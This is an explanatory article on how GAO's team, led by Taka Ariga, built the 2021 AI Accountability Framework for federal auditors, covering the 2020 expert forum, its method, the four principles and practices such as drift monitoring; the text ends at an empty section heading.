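# How Taka Ariga and GAO developed the 2021 AI Accountability Framework

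## Why GAO set out to audit AI, and who did the work (2018 to mid-2020)

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. In June 2021 it published a guide to auditing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (GAO-21-519SP). The framework sets out 31 practices for organizations that build, buy or run AI, and gives auditors questions to ask and steps to take when checking those practices. Taka Ariga, GAO's first chief data scientist, led the work with Timothy Persons, the chief scientist, and Stephen Sanford, the head of strategic planning and external liaison. They had mostly machine learning in mind, meaning software that infers its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

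GAO dates from 1921 and is led by the Comptroller General, who was Gene Dodaro while the team developed the framework. Its staff examine how agencies spend public money, evaluate whether programs work and recommend changes. Inspectors general do similar work, auditing and investigating from inside individual agencies. In *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*, the Congressional Research Service counts dozens of these offices that Congress created by law. Inspectors general face the same difficulty as GAO when an agency starts using AI, and the framework is also for them.

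### What an auditor works with

An auditor compares what an agency did with what it should have done. This requires criteria, which might come from a law, a contract or the agency's own stated objectives, and evidence of what happened. GAO publishes a manual relevant to each.

The Government Auditing Standards, or Yellow Book, set the rules for how government auditors work and what evidence can support a finding. Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant, valid and reliable. GAO sorts evidence into three kinds. Testimonial evidence is what people tell auditors in interviews or at an expert forum. Documentary evidence is existing material, such as contracts, invoices and database extracts, which auditors often use to check what people have told them. Physical evidence is what auditors observe directly.

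The Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government, or Green Book, are written for managers. Internal control is the set of policies, directives and routine checks that gives an organization reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives. The Green Book divides it into five components (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring), which contain 17 principles. Auditors can turn these into criteria, so if managers are supposed to assess their risks, an auditor can ask to see the assessment.

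Both manuals are general. They require relevant and reliable evidence, but an auditor examining a machine-learning system still has to work out which records of the training data would count and how many wrong predictions are too many.

### From a survey of AI to a data science lab

GAO's first broad look at AI was a technology assessment rather than an audit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018, GAO-18-142SP) grew out of a two-day forum that Dodaro convened in July 2017 with help from the National Academies, the private bodies that advise the government on science. It covered cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, and was meant to explain to policymakers the benefits and harms AI might bring to those fields.

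It still raises the problem of checking AI throughout. For criminal justice, where police and courts use algorithms to predict crime and to estimate whether an offender will offend again, GAO listed ways of assessing accuracy and bias as a matter for policymakers to explore. For cybersecurity, it asked how anyone would determine whether a machine-learning algorithm complies with legal requirements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to two House subcommittees that June, Persons (2018) reported the views of the forum's 21 experts. One of them thought AI could reduce human bias in decisions, but only if people considered the model's assumptions carefully and, above all, kept verifying its outputs. Some also thought that people could not manage or properly trust a system unless it could explain its actions.

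None of this gave auditors anything to use. GAO classed the assessment as a "nonaudit engagement" and made no recommendations in it. But the framework team later adopted its method, which was to interview experts, read the literature, send participants a reading package, hold a forum, and then have the participants review the draft. The assessment also gave GAO staff experience with this method. Persons was one of the two leaders of the 2018 assessment, and Sanford was an assistant director on it.

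In 2019 GAO set up a new team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, because Congress wanted more and deeper analysis of technical subjects. The plan for the team included a data science laboratory. GAO's *Our Innovation Lab* (2019), a blog post from October of that year, introduced Ariga as chief data scientist and the lab's director. GAO's *Taka Ariga*, his official biography, lists a degree in computer engineering from Johns Hopkins University and then senior posts at the consulting and accounting firms Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and Ernst & Young. His clients there included auditors, compliance and legal departments, and regulated companies. He therefore came to GAO with experience of working for auditors and with technical training that most auditors lack.

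Ariga's first task was to use AI in auditing, rather than to audit AI, and the examples in the 2019 post all describe such uses. GAO's auditors usually looked for improper Medicare payments within one data set; the lab might let them search several large ones together and find dead people who were still receiving money. Machine learning might one day pick out every improper payment in the Treasury's general fund, without statistical sampling. Ariga was also responsible for helping colleagues at GAO think ahead about what new technologies would mean for oversight, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's biographical note *Taka Ariga and Steve Sanford*. The framework is part of that second responsibility. The two are linked, since an office that wants to rely on machine learning for its own findings has to know how to tell whether a model works, though GAO did not give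 this as its reason.

### Principles that nobody could check

When the team started in February 2020, governments already had many statements about how AI should behave. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had issued five principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019, and by mid-2021 46 countries had adopted them. The Defense Department adopted five principles of its own, also in February 2020, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, followed in July 2020. Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for civilian and other federal uses of AI, came in December 2020, so it strengthened the case for the framework but cannot have prompted it.

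Principles like these are hard to audit against. The Defense Department, for example, defines "equitable" as taking deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently cause harm. That is reasonable to ask of a developer, but an auditor who uses it as a criterion has to know which steps would satisfy it, what records should document them, and how much bias may remain afterward. GAO described the gap in similar terms, noting that principles and frameworks existed but that there was "limited information" on how organizations would carry them out in a way that let outsiders assess the result.

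Sometimes more basic things were missing, such as a list of AI systems, without which it is hard to audit them. In June 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general recommended that the department adopt a standard definition of AI and set up a central repository of its AI projects.

Some practical guidance did exist, however. A 2019 Canadian directive requires departments to complete a questionnaire on risks and impacts before they put an automated decision system into production. Britain's data protection regulator published guidance in July 2020 that included a method for auditing AI, though only for compliance with data protection law. GAO noted that the intelligence agencies' framework of June 2020 went into more detail than the rest on technical questions and procedures. GAO's bibliography also includes a 2017 AI auditing framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional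 body, and an October 2020 paper on auditing machine-learning algorithms by the national audit offices of five European countries. In AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, Ariga called GAO's report "really the first of its kind" to turn such aspirations into practices, procedures and questions. That claim is somewhat too broad. It is best supported for U.S. federal auditing across all agencies, where the sources GAO collected include no comparable document.

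### Why AI is hard to audit

GAO says an AI system can be a "black box" for two reasons. Its inner workings may be very difficult for anyone to understand, including its makers, or the vendor may understand them but decline to reveal them because they are proprietary.

For an auditor, these are different obstacles. An agency can deal with secrecy before it signs a contract by writing in access to the data and the model. Ariga pressed the point publicly soon after the framework appeared; *Federal watchdog says A.I. vendors need more scrutiny* (Vanian, 2021) reported his warning that companies selling AI to the government should expect a harder look at their products. Contract terms don't help when nobody can explain why a model produced a given score. Full access to its code will not settle whether the score is fair, so the auditor has to examine the data that went in, the results that came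 out and the choices that people made in between.

GAO cited a 2019 *Science* article by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues to illustrate unintended consequences, and the example shows why those choices deserve so much attention. American health care providers used a predictive model to find patients with complex needs who might benefit from "high-risk care management", a program of additional help. The model gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input. Yet the researchers found that Black patients were at higher risk of bad health outcomes than White patients with the same score.

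The fault arose because the developers had the model predict spending on care as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same level of need, so a model that predicted spending would give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. The program would then pass over people it was meant to help.

This system might well have passed a simple audit. The model did not use race, and an auditor who checked whether it predicted what its developers had built it to predict could have been satisfied, because a model can forecast spending well and still be a poor guide to need. To find the problem, someone had to ask what the score was for, notice that the model predicted something else, and compare outcomes between racial groups, which requires data on race. An auditor therefore has to take the criterion from the program's purpose and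 gather evidence beyond the model's own measure of success.

GAO's other example came from research on predictive policing by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They applied a policing algorithm to a police database and found that it worked as intended, so inspecting only the software would again have revealed no malfunction. But police records do not represent all crime, and the tool identified low-income and minority communities as targets regardless of the true crime rates.

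### A shared project

Questions like these call for people who understand models, people who understand audits and people who know how to question experts, and GAO drew the team from several units. Ariga, Persons and Sanford signed the foreword. Persons was managing director of Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, where Ariga ran the Innovation Lab. Sanford was managing director of Strategic Planning and External Liaison, which had co-led the 2018 assessment. Steven Putansu, a senior social science analyst who moderated at the September 2020 forum, came from a third unit, Applied Research and Methods.

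Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel served under them as assistant director. Sean Manzano was analyst-in-charge until November 10, 2020, two months after the forum, when Dennis Mayo took over. In the acknowledgments, GAO credits these three and eight others with key contributions and thanks 17 more staff members. It lists most of them by name alone, so it is difficult to tell what mix of disciplines worked below these three.

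It is fair to credit Ariga with jointly leading the work on the framework and with much of its public explanation. He signed the report first, GAO named him as its contact, and he became the framework's most visible spokesman. The podcast page of EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?* calls Ariga and Sanford "the authors" and leaves Persons out, while *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, in INTOSAI Journal, the periodical of the world's national audit offices, lists all three as contacts. The second version fits the report better. Persons and Sanford had already taken a GAO study of AI from forum to publication, and Persons headed the team in which Ariga worked. Nothing GAO has published ties a particular practice, or the division into four principles, to Ariga or any other member of the team.

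### When the work began, and at whose request

GAO dates the work from February 2020 to June 2021. Some later accounts start it with the forum, and GAO has encouraged this by writing in a 2023 summary that it developed the framework "following the forum". The project was seven months old when the forum met in September 2020. The team had already interviewed experts and searched the literature, and it drew on both for the reading package it sent to participants. It had also framed the questions that the experts at the forum responded to.

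It is harder to establish who first wanted the framework. GAO (2014) describes three ways its work begins: a committee or member of Congress requests it, a law or committee report requires it, or the Comptroller General starts it on his own authority. GAO addressed the framework to Senator Roger Wicker, the senior minority member of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In the letter to him, the three signatories mention neither a request nor a mandate, and they present the framework as an example of GAO's foresight. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Comptroller General started the work on his own authority.

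The 2018 assessment shows that a congressional request can originate with GAO. According to GAO, its staff identified the topic and Dodaro decided to hold a forum. GAO then briefed the staff of both parties on the House science committee, who wrote a letter requesting the work. So even if a letter from Wicker exists, it would not show that the framework began in the Senate, and GAO's own initiative remains the more likely origin.

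## What the experts said at the September 2020 forum

The Comptroller General's Forum on the Oversight of Artificial Intelligence took place on September 9 and 10, 2020. Gene Dodaro hosted it, and according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2020*, the agency's strategic planning and science teams led it jointly. GAO set the forum five questions:

- Which existing standards and governance frameworks could outside assessors apply to AI systems?
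- How could assessors identify and reduce bias and ethical problems?
- Which control activities would help keep public-sector AI accountable?
- What tools would help an assessor evaluate a system across its life cycle, from design to continuous monitoring?
- What risks and challenges come with using AI in the public sector?

The reading package briefly outlined the issues for participants in each of the five sessions. The second day's agenda divided audit evidence into governance, data, and models and algorithms. Those headings are close to three of the finished framework's four principles, which suggests that GAO had part of the framework's structure in mind before the experts spoke.

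The experts almost certainly met online, though GAO does not say. Its staff had teleworked as much as possible since March 13 because of COVID-19, and in November GAO expected to stay almost entirely virtual until at least the end of the year. The participants' workplaces ranged from San Francisco to Paris. The agenda lists all times in Eastern, and the 10:30 a.m. start was 7:30 a.m. in California and 4:30 p.m. in France.

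Dodaro opened the forum with Timothy Persons and James-Christian Blockwood. Blockwood was then head of strategic planning, a post Stephen Sanford held by the time the framework appeared. The agenda lists Taka Ariga at the top of the first session but doesn't describe his role. Six experts then had seven minutes each to present, and the whole group had 15 minutes for discussion, which left Ariga about three minutes of the hour if the session kept to time. Steven Putansu moderated after that. In each later hour, a few named experts talked for 40 minutes before a 20-minute open discussion. Evidence took up three of the seven hours, more than any other subject.

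### Who took part

GAO chose 23 experts from 20 organizations based on their expertise, the influence of their organizations, references in the literature and recommendations from people GAO had interviewed. This is a sensible way to find recognized specialists, though it favors people whom other specialists already know.

Going by the jobs they appear to have held at the time, seven came from nonprofit organizations, four from universities and three from companies. Three worked for federal agencies, three for inspectors general, two for New York State's audit office and one for the OECD. (GAO's list gives their jobs in 2021, when several had moved, and the total of 20 organizations works only with the earlier ones.)

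Elham Tabassi came from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Julia Wasserman led work on AI principles at Google Cloud, and Francesca Rossi led IBM's work on AI ethics. Daniel Ho was associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Deborah Raji, whom GAO lists as a fellow at Mozilla, had previously been at the AI Now Institute. Daniel Kahn Gillmor was a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

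The audit offices sent people with different jobs. Tina Kim was a deputy comptroller in New York whose office later audited AI. Tamara Lilly ran audits for the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, and Caryl Brzymialkiewicz had been that office's chief data and analytics officer. Anissa Nash directed audits of cyberspace operations for the Defense Department's inspector general.

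GAO includes "individuals affected by AI systems" among the perspectives at the forum, but nobody on the participant list appears in that capacity. Gillmor probably came closest, since the ACLU represents people in disputes with the government. An advocate can describe what happens when an algorithm wrongly denies someone a benefit, but only secondhand. The list also has no one from a city or county government and no one with a contracting job title, although participants would look to contracts to solve one of the forum's main problems.

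GAO's 2021 blog post *Our New Framework for Artificial Intelligence (video)* also mentions "international partners". Karine Perset represented the OECD. Raji was based in Canada, as was Ashley Casovan, who headed a nonprofit for responsible AI. No other country's national audit office took part in the forum, even though five in Europe published their own paper on auditing machine learning later in 2020.

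### How GAO reported the testimony

An appendix to the framework summarizes the forum by session, with unattributed quotations in boxes. "Forum participants" means that more than one person raised a point, so a view reported this way could belong to two people or to all 23. The agenda names the main speakers for each hour, which narrows down who might have made a point, but anyone could have spoken in the open discussion.

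This makes some of the testimony hard to weigh. A worry about exposing source code, for example, would mean something different coming from Google or IBM than from an auditor whom a vendor had refused access. GAO also mixes in material from its own reading and doesn't always make clear which points came from participants.

Five participants speak under their own names in GAO's *Oversight of federal Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2021), a short video that Ariga introduces. Their remarks are general, and none addresses the questions that forum participants disagreed on or could not answer. Ho says that external oversight by a body like GAO can promote good governance inside agencies. Ayanna Howard, an engineering dean, says that neither computer scientists, policymakers nor ethicists can find a solution alone.

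### Principles and criteria

The first session, on governance, soon turned to the problem that had prompted the project. One participant said that an organization's AI principles could give an auditor a starting point but not enough criteria to determine whether a system met its objectives. An organization committed to transparency, to use the summary's example, can add a requirement that staff document every design and development decision. An auditor can't measure transparency directly, but can ask for those records and see what is missing.

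Another participant thought that AI principles should be specific to AI, possible to put into practice, suited to their context, flexible enough to last, and helpful to innovation and trust. Some of these requirements conflict, since it is harder for an auditor to hold an agency to a more flexible principle.

The experts agreed more readily on the elements of good governance, such as documented goals, defined roles and a policy for managing risk. They also wanted ethics committees that included lawyers, developers and senior executives, as well as input from outsiders, including people the system would affect. A participant whose organization had set up an ethics board said the board needed enough power to make decisions. For checking the systems themselves, participants pointed to certification schemes then in development and to "nutrition labels" that describe what a data set contains,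 which populations it covers and what is missing.

In the second session, participants identified three sources of audit criteria. The first was an agency's own objectives, requirements and internal controls, since an auditor can check whether the system meets them. The second was laws and government guidance, including rules on open data and privacy. The third was established cybersecurity and data privacy standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, which auditors could draw on until standards for AI existed.

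All of these have limits. An agency's own requirements may be badly chosen, as they were for the health care model that predicted spending instead of need. The borrowed standards cover data management and security reasonably well, but participants said they might not go into enough detail on social and ethical questions. GAO supports this by citing NIST, which doubted whether there was yet enough scientific and technical basis for standards in those areas. One participant complained that people in government confused AI governance with general IT governance, and so left out social and ethical questions.

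The experts also lacked agreed definitions. Several said that nobody could turn principles into technical requirements without a consensus on what the principles meant. One wanted a common vocabulary before people developed metrics and tests, so that they would know what they were measuring. But participants said that a definition suited to one program might not suit another, and gave fairness as an example.

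Suppose, for example, that an agency uses a model to flag fraudulent claims for investigation, and that 10 percent of claims from one group are fraudulent, compared with 5 percent from another. A perfectly accurate model would flag claims from the first group at twice the rate. It would pass an audit that defined fairness as equal accuracy but fail one that defined it as equal rates of investigation.

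The forum did not settle how to combine common definitions with room for differences between programs. GAO eventually left the choice to each organization. Ariga told AFCEA that the framework deliberately does not define AI or ethics, and that assessors instead consider whether an organization has stated its values and how its processes could be checked against them. This gives auditors a basis for assessment, but it also means that agencies with less demanding values are held to a lower standard.

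### Expertise and access in the public sector

Participants thought government systems needed to be more explainable and transparent than private ones. They noted that many of these systems only inform decisions that people make. A judge, for instance, can overrule a model's estimate of whether an offender will reoffend. One participant said such cases require a clear explanation of both the judge's role and the system's.

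Auditors often lacked the knowledge to examine AI systems. One participant, speaking as a cybersecurity auditor, said auditors understood security and compliance but needed data scientists to explain what the algorithms did and whether they produced the expected results. Participants suggested training staff, hiring experts or borrowing them. Federal agencies can, for example, take people on temporary assignment from universities and state and local governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

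Participants also advised auditors to work closely with the technical experts developing the AI project. This helps auditors learn how a system works, but the summary doesn't discuss the risk of relying on developers, who are among the people under audit. Auditors have to check the developers' explanation of their own model. Borrowed experts with no stake in the project would be a safer source, where an audit office can get them.

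More expertise would not make every system understandable. Participants said that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly, even when an auditor has the software, the data and the trained networks. They recommended recording the main decisions throughout a system's life, and one mentioned tools that generate explanations automatically.

Auditors would often not have full access to a model. Participants said that commercial developers might refuse to show source code or explain how they had built a model, because they feared that someone would reverse engineer it or that they would lose control of their intellectual property. Giving an auditor the training data could also violate people's privacy, for example if the data included patients' medical records.

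As a remedy, participants wanted contracts to guarantee agencies the test results and other key information about the data and the model. Canada's rule, which GAO gives as an example, goes further. According to GAO, the Canadian government keeps the right to access and test automated decision systems, including every released version of their proprietary software components, when a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding requires it. Safeguards against unauthorized disclosure apply.

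GAO's citation shows that its staff had consulted the Canadian directive in April 2020, more than four months before the forum, so the example may have come from them rather than from a participant. The rule is a good answer to commercial secrecy because the vendor knows the terms before it sells and the government needs a specific reason to use its right. It would not help an agency that had already signed a contract without such a clause. Ariga later took a similar position on purchased systems. He told AFCEA that GAO wanted audit rights over data and the underlying technology, and that contractors should leave behind the documentation an agency would need to maintain and change a system.

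### What an auditor should collect

The fourth session produced the most practical advice. For governance, participants suggested that auditors collect strategic plans, organizational charts, risk management plans and records of appeals. The summary also explains how to test such documents. An organizational chart shows who is supposed to be responsible, and meeting minutes show whether those people actually meet and what risks they discuss.

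Appeals are especially useful to auditors because they come from people who think the system made a mistake. Participants wanted auditors to look at the complaints, how quickly the organization handled them and whether it changed the system in response. One participant's organization took five years to resolve disputes, and another's had a seven-year backlog. An auditor could learn a good deal about an agency's commitment to accountability from delays that long, even if the appeals process was well designed on paper.

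Auditors should find out who collected the data, how, and in what context, and what has happened to it since. Participants paid particular attention to labels, the descriptions that people attach to images or text so that a model can learn from them. When labelers disagree about an item, an organization may discard it. One participant warned that this can introduce bias. The model then never learns from the cases that people found hard. Good data can also become unsuitable when the setting changes. For example, a model trained on images from the United States may give inaccurate results in another country.

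Participants recommended documenting models, for example with model cards, which summarize a model's inputs, outputs and measured performance. Auditors could also review an agency's tests or run their own, such as checking that outputs stay within set limits or feeding in large amounts of random data to see whether the system crashes. Participants wanted organizations to keep a snapshot of each version, with enough information to reproduce its past decisions. Otherwise, someone who appeals a decision may get an explanation based on a later version of the model than the one used to make it.

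The participants agreed less about reading the code. One said that a copy of it might give auditors the detail they needed to understand a model. Others said that code review takes a long time and requires skills that auditors may not have. One of them said such audits might take up to five years and would then be a poor use of public money. GAO doesn't say what kind of system that person had in mind or what the estimate was based on, so it is better treated as a general warning about slow audits than as a reliable figure.

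In its one-page summary of the performance principle at the front of the framework, GAO includes the forum's point that organizations should give outside assessors a copy of the model or algorithm code, but leaves out the doubts recorded in the appendix. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor may want a right to the code for the rare case that depends on it while relying on test results and records in most audits. Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, the team's assistant director, later told AFCEA that documentation was the key method for auditing AI.

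### Testing for bias

The last session began with the same problem of definitions, as participants said that bias and equity mean different things in different contexts. They advised organizations to state in advance which kinds of discrimination they are concerned about and which data they will use to look for it. An auditor could then compare the system's performance across demographic groups. Participants also wanted auditors to ask whether the public knew the government was using the system, whether the agency had listened to communities at risk of mistreatment before deploying it, and whether people could appeal.

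Comparing groups requires data on characteristics such as race, sex and age, which participants called protected class information because anti-discrimination law covers them. One participant said that some organizations avoid collecting this data or taking steps to reduce bias because they fear legal claims. Another said that, to an auditor, an organization that says it cares about gender discrimination but deliberately records nothing about gender is clearly not testing for it.

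Some organizations use a substitute, such as zip codes in place of race. This may reduce their legal exposure, but one participant warned that substitutes can themselves contribute to bias. They are also a weak basis for a test, since people of different races share zip codes.

Participants said that AI systems should "incorporate or otherwise use" protected class information. That wording covers both feeding race into a model as an input and using it only to compare the model's results afterward. The researchers who found the bias in the health care model used race only for the comparison. An organization worried about the first practice could still adopt the second, but it would then have evidence of any disparity in its own files, which some organizations apparently want to avoid.

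The forum did not resolve this tension. Participants asked auditors to be aware of it and to consider an organization's legal concerns, but GAO's summary has no advice on what to report when the data needed for the test do not exist.

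## How the team turned the evidence into a published framework (September 2020 to June 2021)

When the forum closed on September 10, 2020, the team had testimony from 23 experts and seven months of earlier research. It then took the team more than nine months to turn this material into 31 practices. GAO describes the method in an appendix to the framework.

### Collecting the material

The team held 34 interviews with people from 15 federal agencies, departments and inspector general offices, one state body, one international body, and various universities, companies and nonprofits. GAO says the interviewees included software developers, attorneys, civil liberties advocates and people affected by AI systems, but it does not name them or say how many came from each group. The team chose interviewees by the same criteria as forum participants, including referrals from earlier interviewees,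 so the same specialist could give an interview, join the forum and recommend reading.

A GAO research librarian helped the team search databases such as Scopus and ProQuest for work published from January 2013 to the summer of 2020. The team selected 58 publications for close reading and added 10 that experts had recommended. It later found more sources, including the European audit offices' October 2020 paper, which GAO cites when it warns against testing a model on its own training data. A model tested this way does better in the test than in real use because it has already been trained on the test data.

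### The rule of two sources

The team listed the practices it found in this material and classified each source as testimonial or documentary. It counted a practice as key only when two or more independent sources had stressed its importance to putting an AI system into use. The team also checked whether each practice was relevant to the Yellow Book and the Green Book, GAO's manuals on auditing and internal control, and whether it applied broadly or only in certain circumstances. GAO says it also used professional judgment, partly to leave agencies room to handle trade-offs.

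Auditors are used to corroborating what people tell them, and the rule helps keep one expert's favorite idea from becoming an expectation for the whole government. For example, one forum participant suggested that organizations without data on race could estimate it from people's surnames and where they live. GAO reported this in a footnote but did not make it a practice.

But two sources can agree that a practice is important without either having evidence that it works, and no step in GAO's method compares organizations that follow a practice with organizations that don't. The two-source rule is also easy to meet when the material includes 68 publications and a two-day discussion among 23 people. Yet it would exclude a useful practice that only one expert had thought of.

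The word "independent" is harder to interpret, because GAO does not define it and several forum participants had also written documents in the bibliography. For example, GAO attributes its advice in practice 3.2, on performance metrics, to literature and forum participants. One of the two publications it cites there is a 2019 paper on model cards that Deborah Raji co-wrote. The other comes from a documentation project that Jingying Yang had led at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Raji and Yang both took part in the forum. If either of them spoke in favor of metrics there, GAO could have counted one person's view twice, once as testimony and once as literature. GAO does not say whether it guarded against this. Documents can overlap too. For instance, GAO cites both Singapore's model framework for AI governance and the World Economic Forum's guide to applying it.

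Readers can't redo the count because GAO does not publish a table matching practices to sources. The footnotes only partly make up for this. For example, GAO's explanation of practice 2.5, on artificial and filled-in data, cites no particular publication or participant.

However, the documents came from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits in several countries, so support for most practices probably did not come down to one person who both wrote and spoke. Few people would dispute that an agency should define what its system is for, or record where its data came from. GAO also wanted to have something in place while the technology was still changing. In FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*, a news report from the week of publication, Taka Ariga said that GAO had decided not to wait for "some technology maturity plateau". That is a good reason to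 publish on the strength of expert agreement, but an auditor who cites a key practice is still citing informed opinion rather than evidence of results.

### Who checked the draft

GAO sent every forum participant the draft framework and an outline of the forum's findings. The team incorporated participants' comments and edits "as appropriate". Specialists inside GAO also commented. GAO does not say how many participants replied or what their comments changed.

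GAO's online summary calls this "independent validation". The reviewers were independent of GAO, but their testimony had gone into the framework. They were well placed to notice if GAO had misunderstood them or if a practice would be impractical in their field. An auditor could object to something a company had proposed, and vice versa. They were much less likely to notice what the forum as a whole had missed. GAO still relied on them for this, writing that outside validation reduced the risk of omitting key practices.

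GAO could have checked its framework more rigorously by consulting people who had taken no part in the work, such as the European audit offices that had just published their own paper, or by trying the draft on a working system. GAO does not mention doing either in its account of the method.

### Four principles and 31 practices

According to FedScoop's *GAO says AI oversight framework will help in continuously monitoring agencies*, Ariga told an audience some time after the forum that GAO was working on a "wireframe" with four themes: explainability and transparency, bias and fairness, integrity and resilience, and data quality and lineage. The finished framework is instead organized around governance, data, performance and monitoring.

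Most of the earlier themes are qualities people want in a system. The final headings are closer to the work an agency does, which leaves records an auditor can request. GAO does not explain the change, but Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel told AFCEA that the team wanted language accessible to auditors and evaluators. Monitoring was already one of the Green Book's five components. The framework still covers the earlier themes, with bias appearing under both data and performance.

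| Principle | Practices | How GAO divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | 6 for the organization, 3 for the individual system |
| Data | 8 | 5 for data used to develop models, 3 for data used in operation |
| Performance | 9 | 4 for components, 5 for the whole system |
| Monitoring | 5 | 3 on continuous monitoring, 2 on keeping or expanding the system |

Some performance practices appear almost word for word at both levels, because components that pass their own tests may still work badly together. In all the audit procedures, the auditor collects and reviews certain records and interviews certain people.

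### How a remark about traffic entered practice 4.4

One forum participant pointed out that a system trained on 2019 traffic patterns might not be useful in 2020, because the pandemic had reduced traffic. This could happen even if the software was unchanged and the data was still accurate for 2019.

GAO uses the remark to explain practice 4.4, which says organizations should keep assessing whether a system is useful in its current context. One person's remark could not have produced a key practice under the team's rule. GAO cites no publication in its explanation of 4.4, but it reports that other participants warned about training data that no longer fits current conditions, so some of the support for the practice probably came from them.

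The team made the point much broader by adding changes in laws, resources and risks. It also asked whether an organization has metrics for deciding when to retire a system and a procedure for retiring it. An auditor following practice 4.4 would collect earlier evaluations and inspector general audits, then interview engineers and program managers. In the traffic case, the auditor would want to know who was responsible for noticing in spring 2020 that the forecasts had gone wrong, and whether that person could have the system switched off.

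An agency may be able to correct drift by retraining the model on 2020 data, but a city with half-empty roads may not need congestion forecasts at all. That difference may explain why GAO didn't put the remark under practice 4.2, which covers drift.

### Auditing drift, with an invented example

Under practice 4.2, an organization should decide how much drift it will accept and document the decision. Data drift is a change in the input data compared with the training data. GAO defines model drift as a change in the relation between inputs and predictions. A simple predictive model that nobody has altered can't drift in this strict sense, because it gives the same prediction for the same input. Instead, the relation between the inputs and the outcomes the model is supposed to predict usually changes.

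Suppose a housing agency uses a model to predict which applications for rent assistance are missing documents, so that staff can call those applicants early. In this invented example, 10 percent of applicants in the training data were self-employed, and the agency's monitoring plan allows that share to range from 5 to 15 percent. The plan also requires that at least 80 percent of the applications the model flags turn out to be incomplete.

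| Month | Self-employed applicants (accepted: 5–15%) | Flagged applications that were incomplete (accepted: at least 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 12% | 84% |
| June | 24% | 82% |
| September | 11% | 61% |

June shows data drift, because far more applicants are self-employed than in the training data, although the model's flags are still right often enough. The mix of applicants is back to normal in September, but there is now model drift. The agency began accepting bank statements in place of employers' letters in July, and the model still treats a missing letter as a missing document. An agency that tracked only its input data would have missed the September problem.

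The auditor first collects the monitoring plan and any documents that explain how the agency chose its limits, and can then easily check the results against the plan. The agency set a minimum of 80 percent and got 61, so under practice 4.3 it should have a record of how staff responded to the shortfall. If it has no record, the auditor has a finding based on the agency's own criterion.

The auditor would find it harder to tell whether the limits were sensible. GAO tells auditors to consider whether the organization based them on a risk assessment and whether they suit the use. Say the agency received 1,000 applications in June, of which 200 were incomplete. The model flagged 150, and 123 of those were incomplete, which gives the 82 percent in the table. It missed the other 77, so more than a third of the applicants with missing documents got no early call. The agency's limits would never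 reveal this, because neither one covers the incomplete applications that the model fails to flag. If program managers explained in interviews that a family waits for weeks when the model misses an application, while a needless call takes staff a few minutes, the auditor could report that the agency was monitoring the less serious mistake.

The auditor would still have to work out how many missed applications are too many, because GAO gives no figure.

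### Limits that GAO acknowledged

GAO says that the framework does not specify exact evaluation criteria or an acceptable level of performance, because many of these depend on the use, and that not every practice applies to every system. The framework also lacks specific criteria for cybersecurity and privacy risks. Under Practice 2.8, organizations should assess both, but auditors have to take their criteria from other sources, such as the federal information security law and the NIST guidance that GAO cites.

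Ariga told FedScoop that the team concentrated on what all AI development has in common because working through individual uses "would've taken us decades". This general approach is reasonable, since an error rate that is tolerable in a model that prompts phone calls could be disastrous in one that reads cancer scans. But INTOSAI Journal said the framework "establishes a benchmark" for assessing safety, fairness and effectiveness, which overstates what it can do. Auditors can use it to check whether an agency set limits, justified them and kept to them, but not to determine whether a system is safe enough.

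Officials had also suggested an AI scorecard for agencies in September 2020, and FedScoop still described this as a possible next version when the framework came out. To score agencies on their systems' performance, GAO would need the pass marks it had left out of the framework.

### How Ariga and Khakoo-Mausel defended the design

Ariga told AFCEA that taking an auditor's perspective was probably the most effective way to verify AI's performance and its effects on society. GAO applies that perspective to bias by having auditors ask what developers did to reduce it and whether it worked, rather than telling developers which technique to use.

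The team covered the whole AI life cycle, from design to monitoring after deployment, rather than only models or data sets. Ariga gave drift as a reason to keep checking a system after deployment. An auditor who arrives late can still learn why developers made their early choices if someone recorded the reasons at the time. Agencies therefore get the most from the framework when they read it before they start building a system.

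Congress had recently put a definition of AI into law, but GAO observed that data scientists had not widely adopted it, and GAO relied on a broader set of characteristics. Such a broad description does little harm when an auditor already has a particular system to examine. It causes more trouble when someone is trying to count an agency's AI systems, as FedScoop noted about an earlier audit effort at the Defense Department.

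Khakoo-Mausel defended the decision not to prescribe ethics by saying that committing to values is a job for those who manage and oversee an organization, and should not fall to data scientists, designers and developers. Ariga told FedScoop he was surprised to find that not everyone in government supported accountable AI. Some argued that data scientists should reflect the world as it is, and that biased results were someone else's problem. The team tried not to put too much of the burden on any one group, and making values part of governance helps with that. But developers who think bias is someone else's problem then have little reason to change unless their managers turn the values into requirements.

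Ariga was blunter about vendors than the framework is. Two weeks after publication, he told Vanian that "people can't hide behind their IP [intellectual property]". He said GAO had met with vendors and seen "a lot of nodding heads", but did not know how the industry would react. In explaining practice 1.6, on risk management, GAO says that contracts should provide appropriate access to data, models and parameters, but none of the framework's audit procedures includes checking the contract for such a clause. The omission is surprising because forum participants had looked to contracts to solve the problem of access.

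### Documents or direct access

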